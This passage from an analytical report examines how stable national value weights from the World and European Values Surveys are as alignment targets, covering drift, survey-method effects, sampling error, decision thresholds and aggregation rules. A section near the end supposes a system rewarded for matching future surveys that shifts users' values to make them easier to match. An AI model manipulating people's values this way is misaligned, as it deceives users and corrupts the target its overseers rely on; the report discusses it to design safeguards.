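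Galland's result suggests that the European weights are more stable in rank than in level. If religiosity falls nearly everywhere, the most religious countries are likely to remain the most religious, but more countries will drop below 0.5.

### Moral questions on which countries moved apart

The WVS has included 40 questions about values in all seven of its waves. On 27 of them, the averages of 76 countries moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. The table gives the growth in their standard deviation from the first wave to the last:

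| Item | Growth in the spread of national averages |
|---|---|
| Whether homosexuality can be justified | 141% |
| Whether prostitution can be justified | 94% |
| Whether euthanasia can be justified | 61% |
| Whether children should learn obedience | 42% |

The rest of the seven items that diverged most concern divorce, abortion and suicide. On average, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive on these subjects, while average views in Asia and Africa hardly changed.

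The WVS added countries over the years, and a more varied set of countries would also increase the spread. This can't be the whole explanation, because values also moved apart among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. In that group, however, the spread grew between the 1990s and the 2000s and did not increase significantly afterwards.

Canadian attitudes to homosexuality changed quickly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer on whether homosexuality can be justified rose from 0.49 in 2000 to 0.74 in 2020. In Hong Kong it rose from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap between the two grew by half. Rescaled from −1 to 1, like the European judgement scores, Canada's average rose from −0.02 to 0.48 (own calculation). A system programmed in 2000 to treat negative scores as disapproval would have narrowly classed Canadians as disapproving of homosexuality, and that classification would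 have been clearly wrong 20 years later.

Countries can also change places. Here are the first and latest WVS results for Australia and Pakistan:

| Country and item | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, obedience important for children | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistan, obedience important for children | 32% | 49% |
| Australia, divorce justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Pakistan, divorce justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.15 |

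Australians at first valued obedience slightly more than Pakistanis did, but they now value it far less. The two countries' order on divorce stayed the same, but the gap between them grew from 0.35 to 0.59 (own calculation).

Van Hoorn and colleagues found that the distances between countries are generally stable, but they combined several items into broad dimensions and compared generations, whereas the figures above compare survey years on single questions. The two results need not conflict, because a dimension can stay fairly stable while one of its items changes quickly. The European example uses single items, and its divorce item is one of the seven that diverged most, so the stability of broad dimensions is weak evidence that the example's items are stable.

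### Whether a trend can be projected

A developer might try to update an old profile by extending the trend in values, but Welzel and his critics disagree about how far the data support this. Welzel expects rising emancipative values to bring more countries to democracy. Foa, Mounk and Klassen reply that, on average, these values rose in countries that were already free in 1995 but not in the others, which are the ones that would have to democratise. They weighted countries by population and included only those with at least 15 years of data between 1995 and 2020. They found the same pattern with and without India and China.

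Welzel presents rising trends for the same countries. According to *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, the trends rise because he re-estimates the scores instead of using the survey results directly. He first treats all of today's differences between age groups as lasting differences between generations, then adds an automatic increase for each passing year. The reply charts eight large developing countries, including Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkey, and shows that the procedure turns declines into increases.

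A single survey can't show whether differences between age groups come from a change in national values or from people changing as they age. Suppose today's 25-year-olds score 0.45 on an index where higher scores are more liberal, and today's 65-year-olds score 0.35. If people keep their values for life, 25-year-olds must have scored 0.35 forty years ago, and the country has become more liberal. But if people become more conservative with age, 25-year-olds may have scored 0.45 back then too, in which case the country's values haven't changed.

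Beugelsdijk and Welzel's own results partly support the first step but don't support the second. Generations in seven Western countries kept their individualism for 20 years, but it rose there only through generational replacement, with no extra yearly increase. None of the seven resembles Bangladesh or Pakistan, where the index fell between actual surveys, from 0.38 to 0.30 in Bangladesh and from 0.26 to 0.24 in Pakistan.

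The critics also object that, when extended into the past, the procedure implies that people in Saudi Arabia today are more liberal than Swedes were between the world wars. Nobody can check that, but researchers will eventually be able to compare a projection to 2031 with real data. Until then, a developer who adjusts a profile by projection replaces old answers with predictions from a theory about how people change. The theory is fairly well supported for individualism in rich democracies and poorly supported elsewhere.

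### Crises, wars and the pandemic

A sudden event can change the answers of every generation at once. If most adults have settled views, much of the effect should fade, though people who were adolescents at the time may keep it for life. A survey conducted during a crisis could therefore record a level that lasts only a year or two. For example, if a war raised the religious share by 8 points and half of the remaining effect disappeared each year, 1 point would be left after three years (own calculation), but an alignment target based on the wartime survey would still include all 8 points.

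National value surveys are usually too far apart in time to measure such effects. To isolate the effect of a war, researchers would need comparable interviews from shortly before and after it started. Armenia's religiosity weight, for example, was 0.83 in 2018 and 0.90 in 2021, but there was both a pandemic and a war in between, and the two figures come from different survey programmes.

There is better evidence for the effect of economic conditions, though it is as much about the survey question as about people's values. Clarke and colleagues' experiments with prices and jobs suggest that a country surveyed during high inflation and again during high unemployment could appear to have changed its values when only people's economic worries had changed.

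War can also make people unsure which of their values a survey is about, as happened with Ukrainian refugees who tested the new ESS portraits. Ukraine's latest completed EVS and WVS surveys both date from 2020 and Russia's from 2017, all before Russia's full-scale invasion. These profiles may still be right, but data collected before the war can't show whether they are.

### When the survey changes instead

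Changes in survey methods can look like changes in values. If a country replaces its fieldwork agency and the new one is better at reaching young people in cities, the religiosity weight may fall by 3 points, as much as it would in six years of decline at half a point a year.

The switch to online questionnaires will cause the same problem in the current wave. If online answers put the religious share 4 points lower than interviews do, as assumed earlier, a country that moves entirely online while its true share falls by 4.5 points between EVS waves will record a fall of 8.5 points, almost twice the true one (own calculation). If the true share had risen by 4 points instead, the two effects would cancel out and the weight would look stable.

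Some countries in the EVS used quota samples until 2008, so a comparison of 1990 with 2017, like Galland's, may partly reflect better sampling. This is a serious possibility when the change is in a single country. A fall in religiosity in 15 of 16 countries is hard to explain this way, because the change of method would have had to push nearly all of them in the same direction.

Interviewers don't always follow the questionnaire either. The WVS lets respondents choose up to five qualities that children should learn, but 20,380 people, about 5% of those in the 76 countries, chose more. Someone who names eight qualities is more likely to include obedience than someone limited to five. If interviewers enforced the limit in one wave but not the next, obedience would seem to gain support. However, the divergence between countries is the same with and without these respondents.

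Revising an index's formula can alter a trend even when the survey answers stay the same, as the dispute over Welzel's re-estimated index shows. A developer measuring change should therefore recalculate every year's score from the original answers with the same formula, rather than compare published scores from different editions.

### How long a drift stays hidden

Two surveys with 1,500 interviews each, and the design effect assumed earlier, can differ by 4.4 points through sampling error alone. A slow drift takes years to exceed that. Even then, a true change of exactly 4.4 points would be statistically significant in only about half of all pairs of surveys. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need a change of about 6.3 points. The table shows how long this takes for a steady fall in a weight near 0.5, and how soon two countries would reach the cut-off (own calculations):

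| Yearly fall | Exceeds the 4.4-point margin | 80% chance of detection | Russia falls from 0.51 to 0.5 | Belarus falls from 0.56 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 18 years | 25 years | 4 years | 24 years |
| 0.5 points | 9 years | 13 years | 2 years | 12 years |
| 1 point | 4 years | 6 years | 1 year | 6 years |
| 2 points | 2 years | 3 years | 6 months | 3 years |

In Russia, the preferred value would switch long before a second survey could reliably detect any change. In Belarus, it would switch at about the time the change became detectable. A developer who waits for a significant difference before doubting the profile may therefore wait too long. The real direction of change in these two countries may also be different, because their scores on the emancipative index moved by no more than 0.02 over at least 15 years.

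Judgement scores can change faster. In Canada, the rescaled score on homosexuality rose by an average of 0.025 a year. Two surveys of the usual size should agree to within about 0.05 on such an item, so the change in Canada would have exceeded that margin after about two years (own calculation).

Two surveys nine years apart can measure yearly change only to within about half a point, which is as large as the drift that generational replacement might produce. Four surveys, each nine years apart, narrow this to about 0.15 points (own calculations) if the question stays the same and the trend is steady. But most of the 1,011 items in the WVS time-series file appear in only a minority of waves, so long series are scarce.

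### The age of the data in 2026

Wave 7 of the WVS officially ran from 2017 to 2022, so in October 2026 most of its answers are four to nine years old. If a developer releases a system now and people use it until 2031, those answers will be nine to fourteen years old by then. The European weights come from the 2017 wave of the EVS and are at the older end of these ranges.

If religiosity weights fall by half a percentage point a year, a weight from late 2017 would be about 4.5 points too high today and 7 points too high in 2031. Slovakia's would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.51 by 2031, and Belarus's from 0.56 to 0.49. Changes in the scores under each value could matter more. If acceptance of homosexual couples as parents rose as fast in Italy as acceptance of homosexuality did in Canada, religious Italians' score would have risen from −0.15 to about 0.07 in nine years (own calculations). The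 two items aren't the same, and Italy may have changed more slowly, but the score may no longer be negative.

Countries in the same wave are also surveyed in different years. The WVS finished interviewing in Russia in December 2017 but started in Czechia and Slovakia in early 2022. If religiosity fell by half a point a year in every country, Russia would seem about 2 points more religious than Slovakia even if the two countries were identical (own calculation). Anyone who ranks countries or merges their weights treats these answers as if they were collected at the same time.

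Some alignment targets are much older. Hofstede's original scores describe IBM employees from 1968 to 1973, yet *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* cites recent research that uses his dimensions to test language models.

The same paper examines which years' opinions the models resemble. It uses 75 questions asked in three WVS waves: 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022. Each model estimated the distribution of people's answers to each question. The researchers then measured how much of this distribution would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match a country's real answers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both came closest to the newest wave. The paper suggests that this is because people who rate models' replies during training hold present-day views, and because the internet contains more recent opinion than old.

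The choice of countries may have favored wave 7, the newest wave. For each model, the researchers kept only countries whose wave 7 answers it matched about as well as the average of all countries' answers did. The models matched most other countries less well, so this selects for good fit in wave 7, and some of that fit will be luck that doesn't carry over to earlier waves. A fairer test would choose the countries without looking at the results for any wave.

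If the finding holds up, adding a 2017 profile to a newer model's prompt could make its description of a country less current on questions where opinion has changed since. The test couldn't check this because it had no human answers from after wave 7. With data from the eighth wave, researchers should be able to compare how accurately a model predicts the new answers with and without the old profile in its prompt.

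## When errors in the weights change a decision

Changing the question wording, sample or survey year can shift a value weight by several points. The fourth premise for using the weights as a fixed input is that this variation does not change the system's decisions. Whether it does depends on the formula that turns the weights into a choice, so the same error can change the decision in one system but not in another.

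### The weight at which the verdict changes

Suppose that a system approves of an action when the weighted sum of its judgement scores is positive:

sum = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Here w is the country's weight for religiosity, a is the action's score under religiosity and b is its score under permissiveness. If a and b have opposite signs, the sum is zero at exactly one weight:

threshold = b / (b − a)

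For divorce in Croatia, a is −0.17 and b is 0.28, so the threshold is 0.28 / 0.45 = 0.622. The weight published by Lera-Leri and colleagues is 0.61, which gives a sum of about 0.005, so the system barely approves. It would disapprove if the weight were 1.3 points higher. With 1,500 interviews and the design effect assumed earlier, sampling error alone can move the weight by 3 points. Rounding alone could also change the decision, because the published table gives only two decimals and the unrounded sum could be anywhere from −0.002 to 0.013 (own calculations).

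The table shows some of the closest cases and three clearer ones (thresholds and sums are own calculations):

| Country and action | Weight for religiosity | Score, religious | Score, non-religious | Threshold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia, divorce | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| Serbia, divorce | 0.75 | −0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 | −0.015 |
| Slovenia, adoption | 0.36 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.015 |
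| Poland, divorce | 0.80 | −0.17 | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.068 |
| Russia, divorce | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.20 | None | 0.14 |
| Sweden, divorce | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.76 | None | 0.70 |

Religious and non-religious Swedes both accept divorce, so the weighted sum falls between 0.56 and 0.76 at every possible weight. Both groups in Russia also accept divorce, but less strongly. A system that followed the group with the larger weight could easily switch to the other group's values in Russia after a new survey, but one that used the weighted sum would approve of divorce and disapprove of adoption there at any weight.

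The 34 countries and two actions give 68 verdicts. The scores have opposite signs in only 12 of them, and sampling error in the weight could plausibly reverse only one, Croatia's verdict on divorce (own count).

The scores have sampling errors too. Each sum equals the country's mean answer to the item, so its margin of error is about 0.04 if individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.6. Another sample could therefore reverse the decision on divorce in Croatia, Serbia, North Macedonia and Bulgaria, and on adoption in Slovenia (own calculations). A developer who checked only the weight would miss four of these five cases.

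For the same reason, counting only Croats who call religion *very* important would lower the weight but leave the verdict on divorce unchanged.

### Actions that the survey didn't ask about

Within a single country, the weight adds information only when the system has to judge something that the survey left out.

Suppose a system is judging a proposal to give public money to religious schools. Experts score the proposal at 0.5 under religiosity and −0.3 under permissiveness. The two weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum is positive only if the weight on religiosity is above 0.375. Germany's weight on religiosity is 0.36 in the EVS, which gives a sum of −0.012, and 0.39 in the WVS, which gives 0.012 (own calculations with invented scores). The system would therefore oppose the proposal using the EVS weight and support it using the WVS weight, even though the two German surveys agree as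 closely as can be expected of samples that size.

How often an error in a weight reverses a verdict depends on where the thresholds lie. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an error of 0.03 would reverse about 3% of the verdicts on which the two values disagree. If the values disagreed as often as they do in the European table, that would be about 0.5% of all verdicts. Using a different question about religion can reverse many more. If a third of the Italians now counted as religious no longer were, Italy's weight would fall from 0.66 to 0.44. Under the same assumptions, that would reverse 22% of the verdicts on which the values disagree, or about 4% of all verdicts (own calculations).

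The weighted sum also limits the harm from each reversal. It can be rewritten as:

sum = (b − a) × (threshold − w)

An error in a weight can reverse a verdict only if it is larger than the distance between the true weight and the threshold. In that case, the true sum is no further from zero than the error times the gap between the two scores. For divorce in Croatia, an error of 0.03 can make the system choose wrongly only when the true sum is within 0.014 of zero (own calculation). By the profile's own standard, the country then has almost no preference between the two verdicts.

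This is somewhat reassuring for the developer, but less so for a user. A religious school either gets the money or doesn't, however close the decision was. And if millions of people use the system, the same small error changes every similar decision in the same direction.

A system that follows only the larger weight has no such protection. In Slovakia, divorce scores −0.05 under religiosity and 0.31 under permissiveness. If the weight for religiosity fell from 0.51 to 0.49, this system's score for divorce would jump by 0.36, while the weighted sum would rise by only 0.007 (own calculations).

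### When almost any weights will do

In the 1970s, psychologists argued at length about how to weight measurements when adding them up to predict outcomes such as students' grades. They found that the choice of weights made surprisingly little difference.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gave a mathematical reason. If the measurements are on a common scale and unrelated to one another, a wrong weight reduces accuracy by the square of its error. Someone who uses 0.8 when the best weight is 0.9 loses only 1% of the variation in the outcome that the prediction could have explained. Wainer then supposed that the true weights could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 and that the researcher used 0.5 for all of them. He put the expected loss at k/96 for k measurements, or about 2% for two. His calculation seems to omit a factor of two, and the corrected loss for two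 measurements is about 4% (own calculation), which is still small.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects examples from practice. In one, researchers predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois from ten variables, including test scores and ratings by other students. The predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.69 with the best possible weights, 0.60 with equal weights, and 0.51 on average with 10,000 sets of random positive weights. Predictions that other students made by judgement correlated at only 0.33. Dawes describes the best weights as a "flat maximum" because moving some distance away from them reduces accuracy only slightly.

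Both results hold only if a higher value on each measurement predicts a better outcome and the measurements are not negatively correlated. For example, applicants with good test scores tend to have good grades, so a strong applicant ranks near the top with almost any weights. The equivalent for a value profile is a set of options that religious and permissive people would rank in much the same order.

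### When the values conflict

In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, McClelland (1978) objected that real decisions seldom meet the second condition. Once the decision-maker discards every option that is worse than another in all respects, choosing among the rest involves trade-offs. For example, a commuter who wants to save both time and money usually has to pay more to travel faster.

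McClelland worked out how closely two sets of weights agree about the options. If w is the true weight of the first value, v is the weight that the developer uses, and r is the correlation between the options' scores on the two values, then:

agreement = [1 − (w + v − 2wv)(1 − r)] / √([1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r)] × [1 − 2v(1 − v)(1 − r)])

The formula gives a correlation, where 1 means that both sets of weights produce the same evaluations and 0 means that the evaluations are unrelated. It assumes that scores vary equally on the two values. In McClelland's example, the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and r is −0.93, so equal weights would explain only 12.4% of the variance in the correct evaluations. Ignoring the less important value entirely would be better than weighting both equally, as long as the larger weight is above 0.58.

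Here is the same formula with pairs of religiosity weights from the European example (own calculations):

| Source of the difference | Two weights | Agreement if r = 0 | Agreement if r = −0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error in Russia | 0.51 and 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| EVS and WVS in Germany | 0.36 and 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| EVS and WVS in Armenia | 0.83 and 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A different question in Italy (hypothetical) | 0.66 and 0.44 | 0.91 | −0.03 |

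Even the difference between the two Italian weights is tolerable if the values are unrelated, but if they conflict sharply, the two weights lead to evaluations that have nothing in common. When the conflict is sharp, errors in weights near 0.5 matter most, because the two values almost cancel out and a small change in weight determines which one prevails. Russia's 3-point difference therefore has more effect than Armenia's 7-point difference.

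*Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) found that three ways of weighting the characteristics of cars produced three different "best" cars. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 models on eleven characteristics, such as fuel economy, acceleration and interior size. Some characteristics conflict, since a lighter car uses less fuel but may be noisier and less comfortable.

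Both sides of the argument have cited the same case. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker, and civil-liberties groups feared worse injuries. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each goal should count, so two researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was both more effective and less dangerous than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, but McClelland cites the study's correlation of −0.98 between effectiveness and safety. Equal weights were good enough to improve on a poor starting point, but eight bullets remained that no other bullet beat on both counts, and the choice among those depended on the weights.

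### Which case is typical for AI systems

There seem to be no published figures on how often values conflict in the requests that AI systems receive. Most requests probably involve no conflict between religiosity and permissiveness. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula, for example, should get the same answer with any weights.

A national value profile is meant to help with requests where people in different countries would want different answers. Those requests are more likely to involve a conflict between values than, say, a request for a spreadsheet formula. Errors in the weights would change only a small share of all the system's replies, but they could change a large share of the replies that use the profile.

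McClelland's range for r, from −0.7 to −1, may be too pessimistic for this purpose. He obtained it by simulating options along smooth trade-off curves, and he left out the mildest trade-offs because he thought nobody would need a formula for them. A language model can also write a new reply instead of choosing from a fixed list. If someone asks how to tell devout parents about a divorce, a considerate reply can respect both the parents' faith and the user's decision.

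The European table also suggests only mild conflict. Religious and non-religious people in the same country lean the same way in 54 of the 68 cases (own count), even though one would expect them to disagree about divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. But two actions are far too few to estimate r, so a developer would need scores for a realistic set of requests.

### How aggregation rules pass on errors

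When a developer merges 34 countries into one profile, an error in one country can affect everybody. How much it does so depends on the exponent p in the aggregation rule, which sets how heavily large gaps count. The table shows what happens to the consensus weight for religiosity if every country has equal influence (own calculations):

| Rule | Published weights | Georgia falls from 0.94 to 0.84 | Russia falls from 0.51 to 0.41 | All 34 fall by 0.045 |
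|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (median) | 0.48 to 0.51 | No change | 0.46 to 0.48 | 0.435 to 0.465 |
| p = 2 (mean) | 0.534 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.489 |
| p = ∞ (midpoint of the extremes) | 0.58 | 0.545 | No change | 0.535 |

Errors in most countries' weights don't change the median. Georgia's weight, for example, could fall to 0.52 without affecting it. But the median depends entirely on the two middle countries, Lithuania and Russia. Any number between their weights fits equally well, so the reported 0.504 doesn't settle which value comes first. New surveys might settle it. If the published weights are the true ones, a new round would put every best-fitting number below 0.5 about 24% of the time and above 0.5 about 8% of the time, and would otherwise leave the order open (own calculation). If the order were settled this way, permissiveness or religiosity would come first for 34 countries because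 a few dozen Russians or Lithuanians happened to answer differently.

The same ambiguity covers a wider range in the judgement scores. For adoption under religiosity, the middle two countries are Croatia at −0.41 and Hungary at −0.27. The published consensus is −0.288, but −0.40 would fit the formula just as well (own calculation).

Taking the mean across the 34 countries divides each country's error by 34. Independent sampling errors largely cancel, so the mean of 0.534 has a margin of about half a point, and religiosity comes first with some confidence. But errors shared by all countries don't cancel. If religiosity has fallen by half a point a year everywhere since the 2017 interviews, the mean is now about 0.489 and permissiveness comes first (own calculations).

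With p = ∞, any error in the weight of Czechia or Georgia, the two extremes, shifts the consensus by half as much. Errors in the other countries' weights matter only if they create a new extreme. The rule is meant to protect the country with the most unusual values, but it gives the same influence to a country whose weight is extreme because of a large survey error. If a translation error like the one in Vietnam gave some country a religiosity weight of 0.99, that country would become the new upper extreme and the consensus would rise to 0.605 (own calculation).

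### Decisions that no survey can settle

The choice of aggregation rule can have a larger effect than most of these errors. If countries count equally, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ raises the consensus weight by about 8 points. At p = 1, weighting countries by population instead of equally lowers it by 6 points. Sampling error moves a single country's weight by about 3 points.

The verdict on adoption changes as well. These are the weighted sums of the published consensus scores (own calculations):

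| Setting | Adoption, equal countries | Adoption, by population | Divorce, equal countries | Divorce, by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | −0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Halfway setting | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| p = ∞ | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

At p = 1, a system would reject adoption by homosexual couples if every country counted equally, so that Iceland had as much weight as Germany, but accept it if every person counted equally. The difference of 0.28 is about seven times the sampling margin for one country's mean answer. The verdict on divorce is positive in all six cases because the consensus score is positive under both values.

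A developer can't correct this with better interviews, because whether Germany should count for more than Iceland is a political question. A developer who merges countries should therefore probably justify the choice of p and how much influence each country gets before paying for larger samples. A developer whose system serves only Croatia doesn't face these choices, so errors in the Croatian profile are a larger part of the problem.

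### Whether the model follows the profile

A program that calculates the weighted sum applies the profile exactly, but a language model that receives the profile in a prompt or learns it in training may not.

Researchers usually begin by asking the model survey questions, but its answers can change for trivial reasons. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 WVS questions to open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They changed the style of the prompt, reversed the option labels or replaced the letters A to D with numbers. They read the answers in three ways: from the probability of the option letter, the probability of the whole answer and the text the model wrote. Answers shifted considerably with all three methods, though less in larger models. For some models, looking up the probability of the letter without its leading space changed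 more than half of the answers.

*Measuring the Machine* reports that models sometimes gave different distributions of answers depending on whether the word "God" was capitalized. Capitalization would hardly change the answer of a person who considers God important. The paper's remedy was to ask each question in 6 to 20 versions and combine the results.

Repeating the same prompt seems to cause less trouble. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models the same questionnaire ten times each, and found that a single model's answers varied less than answers from different models, and that the models' answers varied less than people's.

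Changing the language has mixed effects. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Political Compass, a test that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. The economic scores of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, differed by 2.1 points between two languages with the official wording, but by almost nothing with a paraphrase. Differences between languages generally persisted, but their size and sometimes their direction depended on the wording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found nearly the same value profile in different languages, with correlations of at least 0.954. A high correlation shows that the values keep their order but can hide a shift in level, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

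A model's survey answers also may not predict its behaviour. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write everyday scenarios, such as a spouse suggesting that the couple take in elderly parents, each with two actions that reflect opposite answers to a survey question. The models then rated the actions. In most cases, their ratings correlated with their survey answers at only 0.1 to 0.3. A developer who checked that a model rates family as very important would know little about what it advises people with elderly parents to do.

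*Knowing But Not Doing*, however, suggests that models' decisions may be steadier than their questionnaire answers. When researchers rewrote the prompts in five ways, scores on a 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their mean, while decisions in scenarios varied by only 2.5%. But a model that ignored its national profile and always followed its own defaults would also be very steady, so this result is not evidence that models follow the profile.

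*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests more directly whether information about a country brings a model closer to its people. The researchers compared each answer with the national distribution on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a perfect match. With a country in the prompt, the average gap was still between 0.27 and 0.34 for all four models. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match a divided country. If 66% of Italians choose one of two options, a model that picks the same option is still 0.34 away. These gaps therefore can't be compared directly with an error of 0.03 in a weight.

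GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.336 when the prompt said that the user came from the country and 0.270 when it asked how someone from there would answer. Rephrasing that one sentence had about as much effect as replacing Armenia's EVS weight with its WVS weight, a change of 0.07. The second kind of prompt moved Qwen3-235B slightly further from the real answers for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the questions in that format.

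Religion was the easiest subject for the models. Asking for a forecast brought GPT-5.4's answers on religiosity 0.38 closer to the national averages, so its answers without any country information must have been at least 0.38 away on average (own inference). The models did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated it in India and missed its unusually high level in China.

Even the size of these errors depends on the method. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested models on WVS questions in three languages and five countries. The models' measured similarity to people changed significantly depending on whether they reasoned before answering and whether the study used their most probable answer or drew one at random. Two common measures of similarity also correlated only weakly, so a developer could choose a different best model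 with each.

If the errors in the profile and in the model's behaviour are independent, they combine as follows:

total error = √(profile error² + following error²)

Suppose a model typically misses the intended weight by 0.10. If the profile error is 0.03, the total error is 0.104, and a perfect survey would reduce it by only about 4%. If the profile error is 0.22, as in the Italian example, the total is 0.24, and most of it comes from the profile (own calculations; the 0.10 is assumed). For a system built on a language model, a larger sample would therefore improve accuracy little until the model follows its instructions more closely, but choosing the right question about religion is worth the effort either way.

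## Keeping a profile fixed, revising it, or treating it as uncertain

A developer has to give the system some set of value weights even though survey results may change. The developer could keep the old profile, replace it whenever a good new survey appears, or enter a range of weights and decide in advance what the system does when different weights in the range lead to different choices.

### A fixed profile

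A fixed profile makes a system predictable. If Poland's religiosity weight stays at 0.80, a regulator can recompute a decision from three years ago and get the same result, and anyone who objects knows which number to challenge. A fixed profile is also hard to manipulate, because the interviews it is based on are already finished.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists both advantages among six criteria for a good alignment target. People should be able to inspect and understand the target, and a well-resourced third party should find it hard to influence. The paper calls the second property robustness, which differs from stability because a target could resist outside influence and still change with a different sample or question. Klingefjord and colleagues think that the most common training method, in which paid workers compare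 a model's replies, usually meets neither criterion. Someone could bribe the workers or influence the political climate around them, and it is very hard to trace how one comparison affected a later reply.

The main objection to a fixed profile is that, over time, it represents fewer of the people it is meant for. At the rate of generational replacement assumed earlier, more than a fifth of a country's adults in 2031 will have been too young for an interview in 2017 (own calculation). A fixed profile also continues to favor the old majority's view after opinion shifts. If 52% of people called religion important in 2017 but only 47% do in 2031, a system that follows the larger weight in the 2017 profile will still put religiosity first.

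The developer can limit this problem by setting an expiry date for each weight, based on how far the weight is from the nearest threshold and how fast it might change. Russia's weight would then expire long before Belarus's.

### Revision on a schedule

If an old and a new survey are equally accurate, the new one will usually be closer to the truth, since its sampling error is the same size and it has no drift. But each revision brings a new sampling error. If Russia's true weight stayed at 0.51, two successive surveys would rank different values first nearly 40% of the time (own calculation, with 1,500 interviews and the design effect assumed earlier). A system that follows the larger weight could therefore switch back and forth even if Russians' values hadn't changed.

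Averaging the last two surveys reduces the sampling error by about 30%, but makes the profile lag behind real change. Under the same assumptions, the average is more accurate than the newest survey alone only if the true weight has changed by less than about 2.2 points between the two surveys. If the weight falls by half a point a year, it falls 4.5 points between two EVS waves, so the developer should use the newest survey alone (own calculations).

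The new survey may also be worse than the old one. Suppose that interviews measure the weight of religiosity correctly, online questionnaires underestimate it by 4 points, and the true weight falls by half a point a year. An old profile from interviews would then be more accurate than a new online one for eight years (own calculation). A developer who automatically replaced the profile during that time would make the system less accurate.

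A revision policy therefore needs a rule about which surveys are good enough, and the developer should write it before seeing their results. Otherwise the developer can accept surveys that support the system's current behaviour and find fault with the rest.

### When a system influences the next survey

Revision also creates a problem that better surveys can't solve. If a system influences people's values, it helps to determine its own next target.

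*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem mathematically. In the standard model of an AI system that learns from rewards, the formula for the reward never changes. The paper adds a parameter, θ, for what a person currently wants, and lets the system's actions change it:

reward = R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here, s is the situation, a is the system's action, and s′ is the resulting situation. The same action with the same result can receive a different reward if θ changes, so someone has to decide whether the person's earlier or later wishes count. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for such cases. Each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

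For a national profile, θ would be the country's weights. A system rewarded for matching the next survey could match it by following people's values or by changing those values into something easier to match. A developer can remove the incentive to change people's values by never rewarding the system for matching surveys conducted after its release.

The system could still influence people even if it had no incentive to. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites research suggesting that the way people interact with language models can make them trust and depend on the models more, and make the models more persuasive. Even a small effect could add up. Suppose that a system always favours the value with the larger weight and, between surveys, wins over 2% of the people who disagree. After five revisions, a country that started at 0.51 would be at 0.56, and one that started at 0.49 would be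 at 0.44 (own calculation with invented numbers). Sampling error could have decided which way each country went, because they started so close together. If the system instead gave each side's view as often as people held it, the numbers of people won over in each direction would cancel out.

A fixed profile prevents this cycle of revisions, but the system can still influence users' values. A system that keeps giving advice based on values from 2017 might slow a change in those values. The profile would then still match the next survey, and the developer could mistake the system's influence for stable values. To tell them apart, the developer could leave the profile out for a random group of users and later ask both groups the survey questions.

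### How England replaced its health weights

Health economists have used weights from national surveys for decades. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for the National Health Service, relies on EQ-5D, a questionnaire in which patients describe their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A value set, estimated from interviews with the general public, converts each combination of answers into a number, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is being dead. Multiplying that number by years of life gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. NICE then compares a treatment's extra cost with the extra QALYs it provides.

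NICE's old value set came from interviews in the early 1990s, when the questionnaire had three answer levels for each area of health. A set published in 2018 for a newer version with five levels used data from 996 people in England. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that 5.1% of health states count as worse than being dead under the new set, compared with more than a third under the old one.

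Before NICE would use the new set, the health ministry commissioned an independent check. The *Quality review of a proposed EQ5D-5L value set for England* noted serious concerns about the data from all five countries that had used the same version of the interview method, which has since been replaced. Respondents also valued only a small proportion of the 3,125 possible health states, and a statistical model estimated the rest. NICE then asked four outside experts for advice. Werner Brouwer concluded that the data had "important quality issues", while Denzil Fiebig pointed out that there was no gold standard for comparison. There is also no list of correct national value weights to compare survey results against.

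NICE rejected the 2018 set and, in its position statement *Use of the EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (2017, last updated 2019), told companies to keep using the old weights. Researchers could still collect answers with the new questionnaire but had to convert them to the old scale.

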